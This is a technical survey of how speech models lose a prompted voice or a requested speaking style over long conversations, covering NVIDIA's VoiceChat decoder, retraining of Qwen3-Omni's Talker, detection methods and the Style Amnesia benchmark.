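The decoder is based on an older design that had no voice prompt and inferred the speaker from the preceding audio, much as a base model does. Casanova, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *VoiceChat-TTS* that this works less well at the start, when there is no speech to continue, and after a long user turn, when the recent context is mostly silence. They therefore put a three-second recording of the desired voice at the beginning of the decoder's context.

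The decoder never receives the user's audio, so it cannot copy the user's voice as GPT-4o did. If its voice changes, the cause must be the prompt, the text or the decoder's own earlier output.

### The test with one to four turns

Casanova and colleagues built each test conversation from sentences that one person had read for LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings. The decoder spoke one to four turns in a row, and TitaNet, a speaker verification model, compared the result with the voice prompt. The unseen speakers came from the test portion of LibriTTS, while the five seen speakers had recordings in the decoder's training data.

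| Consecutive turns | Similarity, unseen speakers | Similarity, seen speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.778 |
| 4 | 0.685 | 0.778 |

Similarity scores for unseen voices fell by 0.072 over four turns, about ten times as much as for seen voices (0.007). Real recordings of the unseen speakers scored 0.830 on the same scale. Without a score for pairs of different people, it is hard to say whether a listener would think the voice at 0.685 was someone else's. Other measures would not have revealed the change, since the word error rate for unseen speakers rose only from 2.0% to 2.2% and predicted sound quality stayed the same.

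About two-thirds of the loss appears in the second turn. The drop may be more sudden than the table suggests, because the two NVIDIA papers describe the scores differently. The September report gives 0.685 as the score of the fourth turn, but the decoder's own paper gives it as the score for four turns. If each figure is an average over all the turns so far, and the turns are equally long, the second, third and fourth turns would score about 0.66, 0.67 and 0.65. The voice would then have changed after the first turn and stayed nearly constant.

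### Did prompting cause the drift?

*NemotronLabs VoiceChat* attributes the drift mainly to prompting with an unfamiliar voice "rather than a general degradation of persistent decoding". The results for seen speakers support only the second half of this explanation. Their voices stayed stable over the same number of turns, so a few turns of continuous decoding do not damage every voice.

The drift seems to require both an unfamiliar voice and continued decoding; prompting alone does not explain it. Unseen voices scored only 0.028 below seen ones after one turn, but 0.093 below after four. The decoder copied an unfamiliar voice fairly well at first and then partly lost it.

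The seen voices presumably came with a prompt too, because the decoder has no other way to set the voice. If so, every voice in the test was prompted, and the test compares only familiar voices with unfamiliar ones. Three seconds of audio may be enough to select a familiar speaker's voice that is already in the weights, whereas the decoder has to keep copying the details of an unfamiliar voice from the prompt.

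The comparison also covers only five speakers, and the published confidence intervals reflect only the randomness of repeated runs, not the choice of speakers. These voices may have been unusually easy to maintain. Two speakers alone contributed 62 hours of high-quality recordings to the training data, and a voice with only a few minutes of training data might drift more. Casanova and colleagues also suggest that alternating between speech and silence contributes to the drift, which would fit a sudden loss after the first turn.

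A better experiment would use the same people in both conditions. NVIDIA could test the decoder on 40 unseen speakers, add recordings of 20 of them to the training data, and test all 40 again. Running each test with and without pauses between the turns would show how much the pauses matter. NVIDIA could also check whether unseen voices move towards voices that are common in the training data. If they do, this would suggest that training had set defaults that take over when the prompt's influence weakens.

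### Why a prompt loses its hold

Lim, Woo and Kim (2026), in *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, studied the same problem in VoXtream2, a synthesiser that also speaks text as it arrives. They had it read passages of up to four minutes in voices given by prompts of about eight seconds. VoXtream2 regularly discards older audio from its context but always keeps the prompt. The voice it produced still became steadily less similar to the prompt.

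To find out how much VoXtream2's voice still depended on the prompt, the researchers hid the prompt from the model after 30 seconds. At least 16 seconds of the model's own speech remained in its context, but voice similarity dropped from 0.73 to 0.23 within the next ten seconds. AudioLM could continue a voice from three seconds of audio, whereas VoXtream2 seems to have learned to take the voice from the prompt and to rely little on its own recent speech. However, the experiment covered only eight passages, and some of the drop may be a reaction to a context without a prompt, which probably never occurred in the model's training.

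Lim and colleagues then increased the prompt's influence on each prediction. When a transformer predicts the next frame, it gives each earlier frame j a score L<sub>j</sub> and a weight proportional to e<sup>L<sub>j</sub></sup>. They added 1.5 to the scores of the prompt's frames, which multiplies their weights by about 4.5 before all the weights are rescaled to sum to one. They also shortened the context from 625 frames to 375. If all frames started with equal scores, a 98-frame prompt would receive 16% of the weight in a full 625-frame context, 26% in a full 375-frame context, and 61% in the shorter context with the added 1.5.

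With both changes and no further training, the voice hardly drifted. Two other synthesisers drifted even though their developers had trained them on long recordings.

| Speech | Similarity, first 30 seconds | Similarity, 180–210 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Real speakers | 0.849 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.780 | 0.560 |
| MOSS-TTS-v1.5 | 0.757 | 0.679 |
| VoXtream2 | 0.734 | 0.595 |
| VoXtream2 with both changes | 0.770 | 0.754 |

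VoXtream2's context is full after 50 seconds, so the prompt's share of it stops shrinking then, but similarity kept falling for more than two minutes. The shrinking share therefore can't be the whole explanation. Small errors in the voice probably also build up, because each slightly wrong frame becomes part of the context for the next.

NVIDIA's decoder may be losing unfamiliar voices in the same way, since its prompt is only about 37 frames long. Long decoding would then be part of the cause, because it weakens the prompt.

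Results for other synthesisers vary. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) identifies cumulative speaker drift as the main limitation in tests of up to about an hour, ahead of errors in the words. The voice held much better when the model continued the prompt recording than when it used the recording only as a sample to clone. *TontaubeV1* (2026), which describes a synthesiser with a limited context, reports a loss of only 0.013 to 0.020 after about three minutes. A prompted voice can last for minutes if the design keeps the prompt influencing the output.

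### Trained voices over ten minutes

Four turns are too few to show that a trained voice doesn't drift. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, ran 90 conversations of up to ten minutes between a simulated user and each of four models. They compared each model's voice with how it sounded in the first minute. Similarity declined gradually in both Moshi, which has a trained voice, and PersonaPlex, which has a prompted one. It fell late in Raon-SpeechChat and stayed fairly stable in MiniCPM-o 4.5.

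Moshi's decline is evidence that unprompted voices can drift too, and it qualifies the steady results that Kyutai reported for the first 45 seconds. But the conversations also broke down in other ways. Moshi stopped responding so often that 97% of its sessions ended early. PersonaPlex's average score for sensible replies fell from 4.90 to 1.08 out of 5, and its speech sometimes no longer matched its text. A verification model also gives gibberish a low similarity score, so some of the measured drift may be a breakdown of speech rather than a change of speaker.

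Kim and colleagues reduced the loss of voice consistency and speech content by 71 to 96% in three models, using a small amount of LoRA training and a compressed record of older conversation. They trained each model to behave late in a long conversation as it does in a short one, and left the part that generates the audio codes unchanged, so much of the drift in these models probably begins in the internal states that this part receives.

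### A test of the voice alone

NVIDIA's four-turn test provides no evidence about the persona, because the decoder read audiobook sentences and the test didn't use the language model that writes the assistant's words. NVIDIA also trained the decoder and the language model separately, so neither learned from the other's errors.

In another experiment, Casanova and colleagues gave VoiceChat-TTS the words PersonaPlex had produced, with their original timing. The new decoder spoke them more clearly, cutting the word error rate from 5.0% to 2.4%, and left the persona they expressed unchanged.

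Evidence about VoiceChat's persona comes from other tests, such as AdvBench, where the complete system refused all 520 harmful requests. The September report gives PersonaPlex a refusal rate of 8.1% on the same benchmark. VoiceChat's training data included about 48,000 spoken safety conversations. The language model decides whether to refuse and does not receive the voice prompt, so its refusals should not change if the voice drifts. Nobody has tested how well the persona lasts through a long conversation, and NVIDIA trained the system on at most two minutes of audio at a time.

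Most users may never encounter the drift in unfamiliar voices. According to NVIDIA's model catalogue page, *NemotronLabs Voicechat*, the released system does not support making voice prompts from real users' recordings, for security and privacy reasons.

### Detecting drift with speaker embeddings

A single similarity score for a long recording can hide a short lapse. Suppose a two-minute recording consists of 15 stretches of eight seconds, and 14 of them score 0.70 while one, in a stranger's voice, scores 0. The average is still 0.65. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, instead compute an embedding for every eight-second window, moving forward four seconds at a time, and report the lowest similarity to the reference:

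lowest similarity = min<sub>w</sub> cos(e<sub>w</sub>, e<sub>ref</sub>)

Here e<sub>w</sub> is the embedding of window w and e<sub>ref</sub> is that of the reference recording. Because the windows overlap by half, a brief change is less likely to be split between two of them. A small version of Qwen3-TTS with two-minute voice prompts had a lowest score of 0.01 over ten attempts. Wang and colleagues listened to the worst cases and confirmed that they were real changes of speaker or severe distortions. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of windows grows, so interpreting it requires a baseline from real recordings of the same length.

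*A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares parts of a recording with each other, so it needs no reference. The abstract mentions overlapping segments, but the method described in the paper cuts each recording into three consecutive segments. It computes the similarity between neighbouring segments and gives the two scores to a text model, which classifies whether the speaker changed. On 128 constructed recordings, half of them with drift, GPT-4o achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 90.7%, compared with 61.7% for a fixed threshold of 0.90.

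The threshold is a very weak baseline. Half the recordings drift, so a program that always answered "drift" would score 66.7%. The text model receives only two numbers, so a simple rule fitted to the same data might do as well. The gradual examples were cross-fades between two people's recordings, which is not quite how a synthesiser's voice drifts.

Comparing neighbouring segments can also miss slow drift. If each segment has a similarity of 0.97 to the one before, the angle between their embeddings is about 14 degrees. Five such steps in the same direction add up to 70 degrees, which leaves the first and sixth segments with a similarity of only 0.34. Comparing every segment with a fixed reference avoids this problem.

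### Asking audio models to judge

Another approach is to play the recordings to a model that accepts audio and ask whether the speaker stays the same. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models on 606 dialogues, each in three versions. One was the original, and in the other two, software had converted one of the speaker's five turns, to a voice of the opposite gender in one version and to a similar voice in the other. The models received the five turns and a reference recording.

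The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 64.7%, where guessing gives 50%. It detected 71.6% of the gender switches but only 39.3% of the switches to a similar voice, and it wrongly reported a change in about a quarter of the unaltered dialogues. Most of the other models gave one answer far more often than the other. The best method based on speaker embeddings scored about the same overall, at 64.9%.

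Adding a transcript of the other speakers' turns made most of the models worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's detection of gender switches fell from 70.3% to 3.3%, apparently because the conversation made sense as text, so the model labeled nearly every dialogue consistent. An audio model that checks an assistant should therefore probably receive only the assistant's speech.

The models did better at comparing voices. When choosing which of three recordings best matched the speaker, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 81.5% of the time and the best embedding methods 99.2%. Most of the difficulty seems to be in deciding how much difference counts as a change of speaker. These audio models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more reliable. But Lee and colleagues tested only abrupt changes in single turns, and a slow drift would probably be harder to catch.

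## Qwen3-Omni, where one part writes the words and another speaks them

Qwen3-Omni, which Alibaba released in September 2025, also has separate parts for writing and speaking. Unlike VoiceChat's decoder, its speaking part receives information about how the user sounds. Alibaba published the weights of both parts, which let an outside researcher retrain the speaking part alone and measure how easily its voice changed.

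### What the Thinker passes to the Talker

*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parts. The Thinker, with 30 billion parameters, takes in text, sound, images and video and writes the reply as text. The Talker, with 3 billion, turns the reply into audio tokens. Every 80 milliseconds of speech is represented by 16 codes. The Talker chooses the first, and a small attached network, the multi-token predictor, fills in the other 15. A decoder then turns the codes into sound.

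The Talker receives the reply as text tokens. In the previous version, Qwen2.5-Omni, it also used the Thinker's internal states for that text, but Xu and colleagues dropped these because they carry essentially the same information as the tokens. The Talker has access to the whole conversation so far and still receives the Thinker's internal states for sound and images. One reason for keeping these states is speech translation, where the translated sentence should preserve the original speaker's rhythm and timbre.

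Timbre is a large part of what makes a voice recognisable. In translation, the Talker is supposed to use the information it receives about the user's voice, but in ordinary conversation it has to ignore that information and keep to its preset voice. The design alone therefore does not rule out the kind of imitation OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

In other respects the parts are quite independent. The vLLM project's software for running such models treats them as separate stages (vLLM, 2026). It first sends the Talker the Thinker's results for the whole prompt, then one vector for each new text token, so the Talker can start speaking while the Thinker is still writing. In one configuration, one Thinker supplied text to two copies of the Talker running on other processors.

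### Where the persona and the voice come from

The persona is almost entirely in the Thinker. Alibaba built the Thinker from the text model Qwen3 and trained it to be an assistant through instruction tuning, imitation of larger Qwen3 models and reinforcement learning. Developers can switch the Talker off and still get the written replies. When Xu and colleagues tested whether the model refused harmful spoken requests, they scored its written replies, which got 99.3 out of 100 on AdvBench. GPT-Live also combines two models, but its voice model chooses the words for much of the conversation, whereas the Talker only speaks what the Thinker has written.

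Qwen3-Omni's persona and voice are set separately: the system prompt goes to the Thinker, and another setting selects the voice. For conversations with video, the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends a system prompt that describes the model as "a virtual voice assistant with no gender or age". The same card offers three preset voices: Chelsie, listed as female, and Ethan and Aiden, listed as male. It describes Aiden as having a "gentle, boyish charm". The assistant can therefore say it has no gender while speaking in a voice listed as male or female.

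The prompt also includes an instruction never to mirror the user's pronouns. If a user asks "What am I holding?" and the assistant says "I am holding a cup", it has answered from the user's point of view. Alibaba had presumably seen this happen. The Thinker would make the mistake, and the Talker would read it out in the usual preset voice.

The Thinker determines the wording of a reply, and the Talker adapts its loudness, emotion and intonation to the conversation. Each part can have its own system prompt, so a developer can ask for formal wording in a cheerful tone.

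The Talker's training had four stages. It learned to speak from hundreds of millions of items of speech data, then from a smaller, cleaner collection, and then from pairs of better and worse speech samples. Only the last stage, speaker fine-tuning, gave it specific voices. A label selects one of these preset voices, and the context doesn't need a recording of it. The voices are therefore in the weights, like Moshi's single voice.

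Qwen3-Omni can also imitate other speakers. Xu and colleagues tested its voice cloning in ten languages against two commercial synthesisers, MiniMax and ElevenLabs. In English, its speaker similarity was 0.773, compared with 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. It scored higher than ElevenLabs in all ten languages and higher than MiniMax in five. It is unclear whether the Talker they tested had already undergone speaker fine-tuning. If it had, it kept its general ability to imitate speakers after learning the preset voices.

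### New voices from a few minutes of speech

Alibaba did not release the encoder that turned recordings into audio tokens for the Talker's training, so it was hard for outsiders to train new voices properly. Chen worked out from the model's behaviour that the unreleased encoder was, or closely resembled, the one in Moshi's codec, and then used Moshi's encoder to fine-tune the Talker.

The two new speakers were women, one Chinese and one English. Chen gave the Talker typed requests to read sentences aloud and trained it to produce the speakers' recordings. The LoRA had 6.3 million parameters, about 0.2% of the Talker's size. Training took 800 steps of 0.45 seconds each, or about six minutes, and fit on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

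Chen repeated the training with less speech and compared the results with recordings that the model had not trained on.

| Speech per speaker | Similarity, Chinese voice | Similarity, English voice | Character errors, Chinese | Word errors, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 0.969 | 0.960 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 minutes | 0.965 | 0.959 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 minutes | 0.966 | 0.957 | 5.8% | 5.9% |
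| 2.5 minutes | 0.968 | 0.955 | 5.7% | 5.9% |

With 2.5 minutes of speech, both voices scored within the range for real recordings of one person (0.953 to 0.970). More speech mainly reduced the errors. But the number of training steps stayed the same, so the model went through the smallest set about 65 times and the largest about seven. Each row also comes from a single training run.

The English voice is better evidence than the Chinese one. The verification model barely distinguishes the Chinese speaker from Chelsie, the preset Chen used as the starting point for both new voices, so the Chinese voice would have scored well even if the training had changed little.

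Chen also trained each part of the Talker separately. Training only the main network gave the English voice a similarity of 0.958, while training only the multi-token predictor gave 0.880. Although the predictor produces 15 of the 16 codes, including most of the acoustic detail, it works from the main network's output, which presumably already specifies the voice.

The training also overwrote existing presets. When Chen selected Chelsie or Aiden, the model answered in the new voices, with similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Aiden had been a man's voice and now sounded like a woman's. Chen attributes this to the LoRA, which changes weights that all the voices share.

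The new voices were clear. On the test sentences, the original model with its preset voices had error rates of 12.8% in Chinese and 8.5% in English, while the retrained model in Chen's main experiment had rates of about 3% and 1%.

The Talker also picked up faults from the training data. A widely used software library encodes the last 80 milliseconds of most recordings incorrectly, so about half of them end in a burst of noise. When Chen trained the Talker on recordings encoded this way, 44 to 55% of the generated sentences also ended in a burst. Encoding the recordings correctly removed the problem, and Chen did this in the other experiments.

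### The drift with spoken questions

Before any retraining, the preset voice Aiden was very steady, scoring 0.994 for spoken English questions and 0.993 for typed ones.

This test of whether the model copies its user's voice was easy to pass. Chen generated the spoken questions with Qwen3-Omni itself, in a preset voice. If that voice was Aiden's, copying it would have left the score unchanged. Each question was also a single turn, without noise or interruptions.

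After retraining, the voice drifted towards the Chinese speaker's only when questions were spoken in English. For those questions, the English voice's similarity to how it sounded when answering typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81, and to 0.74 with the Aiden label.

Chen concludes that the LoRA causes the drift, because the original model did not drift on the same questions. In Chen's account, the training appears to have tied the voice more to the language of the prompt than to the speaker label. Each language had only one speaker, so during training the model could predict the voice from the language alone, without using the label.

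A simplified version, which goes slightly beyond Chen's, makes this more precise. Let a be the support that the speaker label gives to the English voice, b the support from English words in the prompt, and d the pull towards the Chinese speaker's voice. Training only has to ensure that

a + b > d

The share of the total that comes from a does not matter. The Talker receives a spoken question as the Thinker's internal states for sound, with no typed English words, so b may shrink or disappear. In that case, the voice switches if a is smaller than d.

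This explains why the label has only a weak effect on the voice, but not why the model would favour the Chinese voice. When a question is spoken in English, a model that had simply learned to match voice to language should choose the English voice. Something else must make the model favour the Chinese voice, or Chelsie's. The verification model can hardly distinguish those two, so the drifted answers may be in Chelsie's voice. The model would then have fallen back on a voice from its original training, which would be better evidence for a persistent default than a switch to a voice it had just learned. A few listeners, or a different verification model, might be able to tell which voice it is.

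### More speakers per language

Chen first tried to fix the drift by adding spoken prompts to half of the training examples, but this made it worse. Chen paired the prompts with answers at random across languages, so a Chinese prompt could come before an English answer. The English voice then switched between the two speakers in every condition, even when reading aloud, where its similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.88. The Chinese voice was unaffected.

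Chen then trained with up to four speakers per language, two women and two men, and ran each version three times with different random seeds. The table shows the results for the English voices when the questions were spoken. Any similarity given is to the speaker's own real recordings.

| Speakers per language | Training | English voices |
|---|---|---|
| One woman | 400 steps per speaker | Drift in every run; 59 of 60 answers are closest to the Chinese speaker |
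| One woman | Two or four times as many steps | Still drift |
| One woman | Spoken prompts in the same language added | Drift, now also for typed questions (0.896) and reading aloud (0.885) |
| One woman, one man | Reading aloud only | The woman's voice drifts (0.864), the man's does not |
| One woman, one man | Spoken prompts in the same language added | No drift (0.988) |
| Two women, two men | 200 steps per speaker | Both women's voices drift (0.804 for the original speaker), the men's do not |
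| Two women, two men | 400 steps per speaker | No drift (0.983) |

The last row best supports Chen's account. If two women speak English in the training data, only the label can distinguish them, because the language of the prompt and the speaker's gender are the same for both. Training therefore has to increase a. With one woman and one man, the label might need to indicate little more than gender, which would explain why the woman's voice could still drift to a Chinese woman's.

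Longer training with one speaker per language did not help. This is the result expected under the account, since more steps do not make the label more informative. Training for four times as many steps mostly damaged the speech, raising the error rate to around 20% in Chinese and between 15% and 21% in English.

The effect of adding spoken prompts in the same language is harder to explain. By this account, they should have taught the model to connect spoken English with the English voice. They repaired the drift when each language had two speakers, a woman and a man, but with one speaker per language they spread it to typed questions and reading aloud. The account is therefore incomplete, perhaps because the number of speakers matters in a way it does not capture.

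For multilingual voices, Chen recommends at least two speakers of each gender per language, each trained for the full number of steps. If that isn't possible, Chen suggests adding spoken prompts in the same language. But according to Chen's results, a developer with only one speaker per language should avoid adding these prompts.

The men's voices may have stayed stable for a reason unrelated to gender. Chen started the women's voices from Chelsie and the men's from Ethan, so the two groups differed in starting voice as well as gender. Starting some of the women's voices from Ethan would separate the two effects. Another useful experiment, which Chen mentions as untested, would use one person recorded in both languages. The voice would then be the same in either language, so the model could not use the prompt's language in place of the label.

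### Steady in use and easy to replace

The original model kept Aiden's voice almost perfectly across typed and spoken questions, yet six minutes of training was enough to give the Aiden label another person's voice. The consistency shows that the label reliably selects the voice, but how well the voice resists further training depends on how the shared weights store it.

For the voice, this fits the default view better than the view that post-training fixes an identity permanently. The loss of Aiden's voice is stronger evidence than the gain of two new ones, because it was a side effect. Chen meant to add the new voices, and a model trained on new speakers should learn to sound like them. But the training included nothing to protect the preset voices. A fairer test would mix in some of Aiden's speech and measure how much of it the model needs to keep his voice.

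The speed of learning also suggests that the Talker could already produce a wide range of voices. Chen's training is not directly comparable to NVIDIA's, which took 48 processor-hours to turn Moshi into PersonaPlex. NVIDIA was teaching the model to follow any voice prompt, while Chen only had to attach two particular voices to labels in a model that can clone voices.

None of this training could change the persona in the Thinker's words. In the experiments with more speakers, Chen generated the Thinker's answers once and had every version of the Talker speak the same text. The reverse experiment would fine-tune the Thinker, for example on the insecure code that makes text models misaligned, and leave the Talker unchanged. The voice would probably stay the same for typed questions but might change for spoken ones, because the Talker receives the Thinker's internal states for sound, which fine-tuning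 would alter.

The evidence comes from one researcher's work on one model. The main experiment used two speakers and the follow-up used eight, all reading Chinese or English. Chen tested only LoRA. The model answered 20 questions per language, each in a single turn, and in the follow-up Chen kept only about the first 20 seconds of each answer. The original presets might drift in long conversations, which these tests didn't cover.

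The same experiments may not be possible on later versions. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with the same division between Thinker and Talker, but Alibaba had not released its weights when Chen wrote. The two parts have also become more closely linked in training. According to *Qwen3.8-Omni*, Alibaba uses reinforcement learning to align the Thinker with human preferences, then trains the Talker with reward signals from the Thinker.

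## Style Amnesia, a test of whether models keep a speaking style

Speaker similarity is not meant to detect changes in speaking style, such as a lost accent, so style needs a separate test. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, posted December 2025, revised July 2026) tested five speech models by telling them at the start of each conversation to keep one speaking style throughout, then checking every reply. None of the models kept every style, and one lost most of its sad tone by the second reply.

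### Four replies in one style

Each conversation opened with an instruction such as "you must consistently speak fast" and an everyday question, such as how to fight off sleepiness. There were ten styles: four emotions, two accents, loud, quiet, fast and slow. Each style had 100 opening questions, so every model had 1,000 conversations, each with four replies. A speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser, linked in sequence, played the user and kept its turns under 20 words.

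Style Amnesia tested 2024 and 2025 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Live, Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio 2 mini, so newer models may do better. For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-5 mini chained to Google's synthesiser Gemini-TTS, which received the style instruction again at every turn.

The researchers used automatic judges to score whether each reply followed the instruction. One classifier labelled emotion as happy, sad, angry or neutral, and another labelled accent as North American or Indian. For speed and volume, the researchers had the same model read the reply's text neutrally and compared the two recordings. A reply counted as fast if it was faster than the neutral reading, so a model that ignored the instruction would score about 50%.

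To check the classifiers, three people listened to each of 720 clips. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the accent classifier scored 0.81 for agreement with the listeners' majority, and the emotion classifier scored 0.51. People also often disagree with each other about emotion in speech, but the accent scores are clearly more reliable.

The table gives the percentage of first and fourth replies in the requested style.

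| Style | Gemini Live | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Step-Audio 2 mini | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 91 → 92 | 82 → 85 | 89 → 84 | 100 → 97 | 71 → 77 | 85 → 82 |
| Neutral | 64 → 69 | 59 → 57 | 45 → 27 | 7 → 5 | 41 → 18 | 73 → 74 |
| Sad | 72 → 51 | 78 → 45 | 85 → 9 | 17 → 1 | 17 → 0 | 62 → 64 |
| Angry | 24 → 8 | 31 → 8 | 39 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 5 → 3 | 17 → 13 |
| North American | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 66 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
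| Indian | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 89 → 26 | 33 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Loud | 57 → 73 | 67 → 56 | 77 → 61 | 46 → 49 | 38 → 41 | 96 → 99 |
| Quiet | 95 → 82 | 93 → 96 | 100 → 99 | 56 → 51 | 69 → 59 | 99 → 97 |
| Fast | 99 → 85 | 89 → 81 | 87 → 80 | 89 → 62 | 47 → 27 | 100 → 99 |
| Slow | 99 → 98 | 100 → 87 | 99 → 70 | 81 → 42 | 40 → 76 | 100 → 100 |

GPT-4o mini's sad style declined the most, from 85% in the first reply to 32% in the second, 18% in the third and 9% in the fourth. Most of the loss came at the second turn, as it did when NVIDIA's decoder drifted away from unfamiliar voices. The conversations stayed reasonably coherent, with average ratings between 3.5 and 4.4 out of 5, so the loss of style differs from the general breakdown of Moshi and PersonaPlex in long sessions.

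With 100 conversations per style, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and many of the smaller changes in the table could be noise. Lin and colleagues summarise the loss with a degradation rate:

D = ⅓ · Σ<sub>j=2..4</sub> max(IF<sub>1</sub> − IF<sub>j</sub>, 0)

Here IF<sub>j</sub> is the percentage of j-th replies in the requested style. For GPT-4o mini in the sad style, D is (53 + 67 + 76) / 3, or 65.3 points. D counts falls in the score but ignores rises, so chance alone makes it positive. A model whose true score stayed at 50% would get a D of about 3. D is also small whenever the first score is low. Step-Audio's D for anger is 1.0, but only because it sounded angry in 1% of its first replies.

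A model cannot lose a style that it could never produce, and many open models lack the skill. *StyleBench* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them and found that LLaMA-Omni2 did not respond to requests for a change of emotion. Kimi-Audio, whose developers trained it on data made for style control, did much better. The anger scores in *Style Amnesia* are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The chain scored only 13 to 17% even with a reminder at every turn, so either its synthesiser seldom sounds angry or the classifier seldom recognises anger.

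### Back to happy and neutral

Lin and colleagues suspected that the styles the models kept were their defaults. To check, they looked at emotion and accent in the speed and volume conversations, where nobody had asked for either. More than 90% of each model's replies in these conversations sounded happy or neutral. The accent was North American in 77% of Step-Audio's replies and at least 99% of the other models' replies.

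These figures also make it possible to estimate how much of an instruction's effect was left by the fourth reply.

| Model | Neutral, no emotion requested | Neutral, fourth reply after request | Sad or angry, no emotion requested | Sad, fourth reply after request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 36% | 69% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 57% | 6% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 27% | 7% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 22% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
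| Step-Audio 2 mini | 4% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The request had almost no lasting effect on the last three models, which sounded neutral or sad about as often as they would have without it. Gemini Live and GPT-4o kept much of the effect, and their sadness scores had stopped falling by the third reply.

The speed scores can be read similarly. If a model ignores the instruction, it speaks equally fast whether it was told to hurry or to slow down, so its "fast" and "slow" scores should add up to about 100. Step-Audio's scores add up to 170 in the first reply and 104 in the fourth, so by then it had lost nearly all control of its pace. Qwen2.5-Omni's "slow" score rises from 40% to 76%, but its "fast" score falls and the sum stays near 100. Its speech probably just became slower relative to the neutral readings, whatever the instruction.

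A further experiment changed the instruction midway. Gemini Live and GPT-4o had to sound angry in the first reply and sad from the second onwards. GPT-4o switched well, sounding sad in 82% of second replies, but this fell to 40% by the fourth. None of its later replies sounded angry, so the other 60% must have been happy or neutral, the only other categories in the classifier. GPT-4o had returned to its usual manner rather than to the earlier instruction.

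Adding a second style also weakened the first. GPT-4o kept an Indian accent in 97% of fourth replies when that was the only request, but in 70% when the user also asked it to speak slowly. Gemini Live's score for speaking fast fell from 85% to 46% when the model also had to sound angry.

### Remembering a style without producing it

Most of the models could still state the instruction, although the name *Style Amnesia* suggests forgetting. Before each later reply, Lin and colleagues asked the model what speaking style it should use. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Live answered correctly in at least 93% of cases. Step-Audio's accuracy fell from 83–89% at the second turn to 55–70% at the fourth.

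Asking the question also helped the models keep the style, because they restated it in their answers. GPT-4o mini's degradation rate fell from 65.3 to 30.3 for sadness, from 49.7 to 14.9 for the Indian accent and from 20.9 to 1.5 for slow speech. GPT-4o's rate for sadness fell from 26.7 to 14.9, though this is less certain, because 15 of its 100 conversations with the question produced no usable speech. Gemini Live improved slightly, and Step-Audio hardly at all.

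In the sadness conversations, GPT-4o mini named the right style every time it was asked, but its speech still lost much of the sadness. The instruction was still available to the model but no longer influenced its speech enough to maintain the style. A model's description of how it should sound is therefore poor evidence of how it does sound. An identity test based on interviews with the model, or on transcripts alone, could show a consistent character that listeners do not hear.

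Lin and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next. They could inspect attention only in the open models, and chose Step-Audio. The style instruction received about 8% of the model's attention during the first reply, under 2% during the second and 0.6% during the fourth. Some decline is unavoidable as the conversation gets longer.

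Text models show the same pattern. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) links the fading of instructions to decaying attention, and counters it by amplifying the model's attention to the system prompt. Lim and colleagues used a similar method for VoXtream2's voice prompt. In *DIAL* (2026), an instruction given once to a text model had almost no effect by the tenth turn, but one repeated at every turn still worked well. The chain's steady scores in *Style Amnesia* are likewise evidence that repetition works, not that a separate synthesiser retains a style better.

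However, the attention figures come from Step-Audio, the only model tested for recall that did not clearly benefit from restating the style. If fading attention were the whole problem, restating the style should have fixed it. But Step-Audio often restated the wrong style, which may explain why this didn't help. Lin and colleagues could check this by looking only at the conversations in which it restated the style correctly.

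#### Words and sound

A speech system can also plan the right style and then lose it in producing the sound. Some speech synthesisers first use a language model to plan how a character would deliver a line. *When the Persona Contradicts the Line* (Park and Li, 2026) tested such a system in Japanese and English on lines whose wording conflicts with the character's mood, as when someone grieving has to say something cheerful. The planner usually chose the right direction for the delivery, but later stages, including the finished sound, could match it much less often. Training the component that converts the plan into emotion values raised the share of correct directions to 75% in Japanese and 84% in English, so part of the failure lay in passing on the plan.

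Lin and colleagues classified the transcripts and the sound separately, for sadness and anger in Gemini Live, GPT-4o and Step-Audio, and found that the emotion faded from both together. This suggests that the instruction loses its influence on the whole reply. If the fault were mainly in the part of the model that makes the sound, the words should have stayed sad while the sound became cheerful.

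It also means that the loss extends beyond speaking style in the narrow sense, since a model that stops using sad words has slightly changed what it expresses. The experiments do not cover the persona more generally. Lin and colleagues left out role-play because they had no reliable automatic judge for it. They also did not measure speaker similarity, so it is unknown whether the voice stayed the same.

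### Instructions in the system message

A developer who wants an assistant to sound a certain way would normally write this in the system message, which models are supposed to follow throughout the conversation. Lin and colleagues tested five styles on three models and found that putting the instruction in the system message usually worked worse than putting it in the user's first message.

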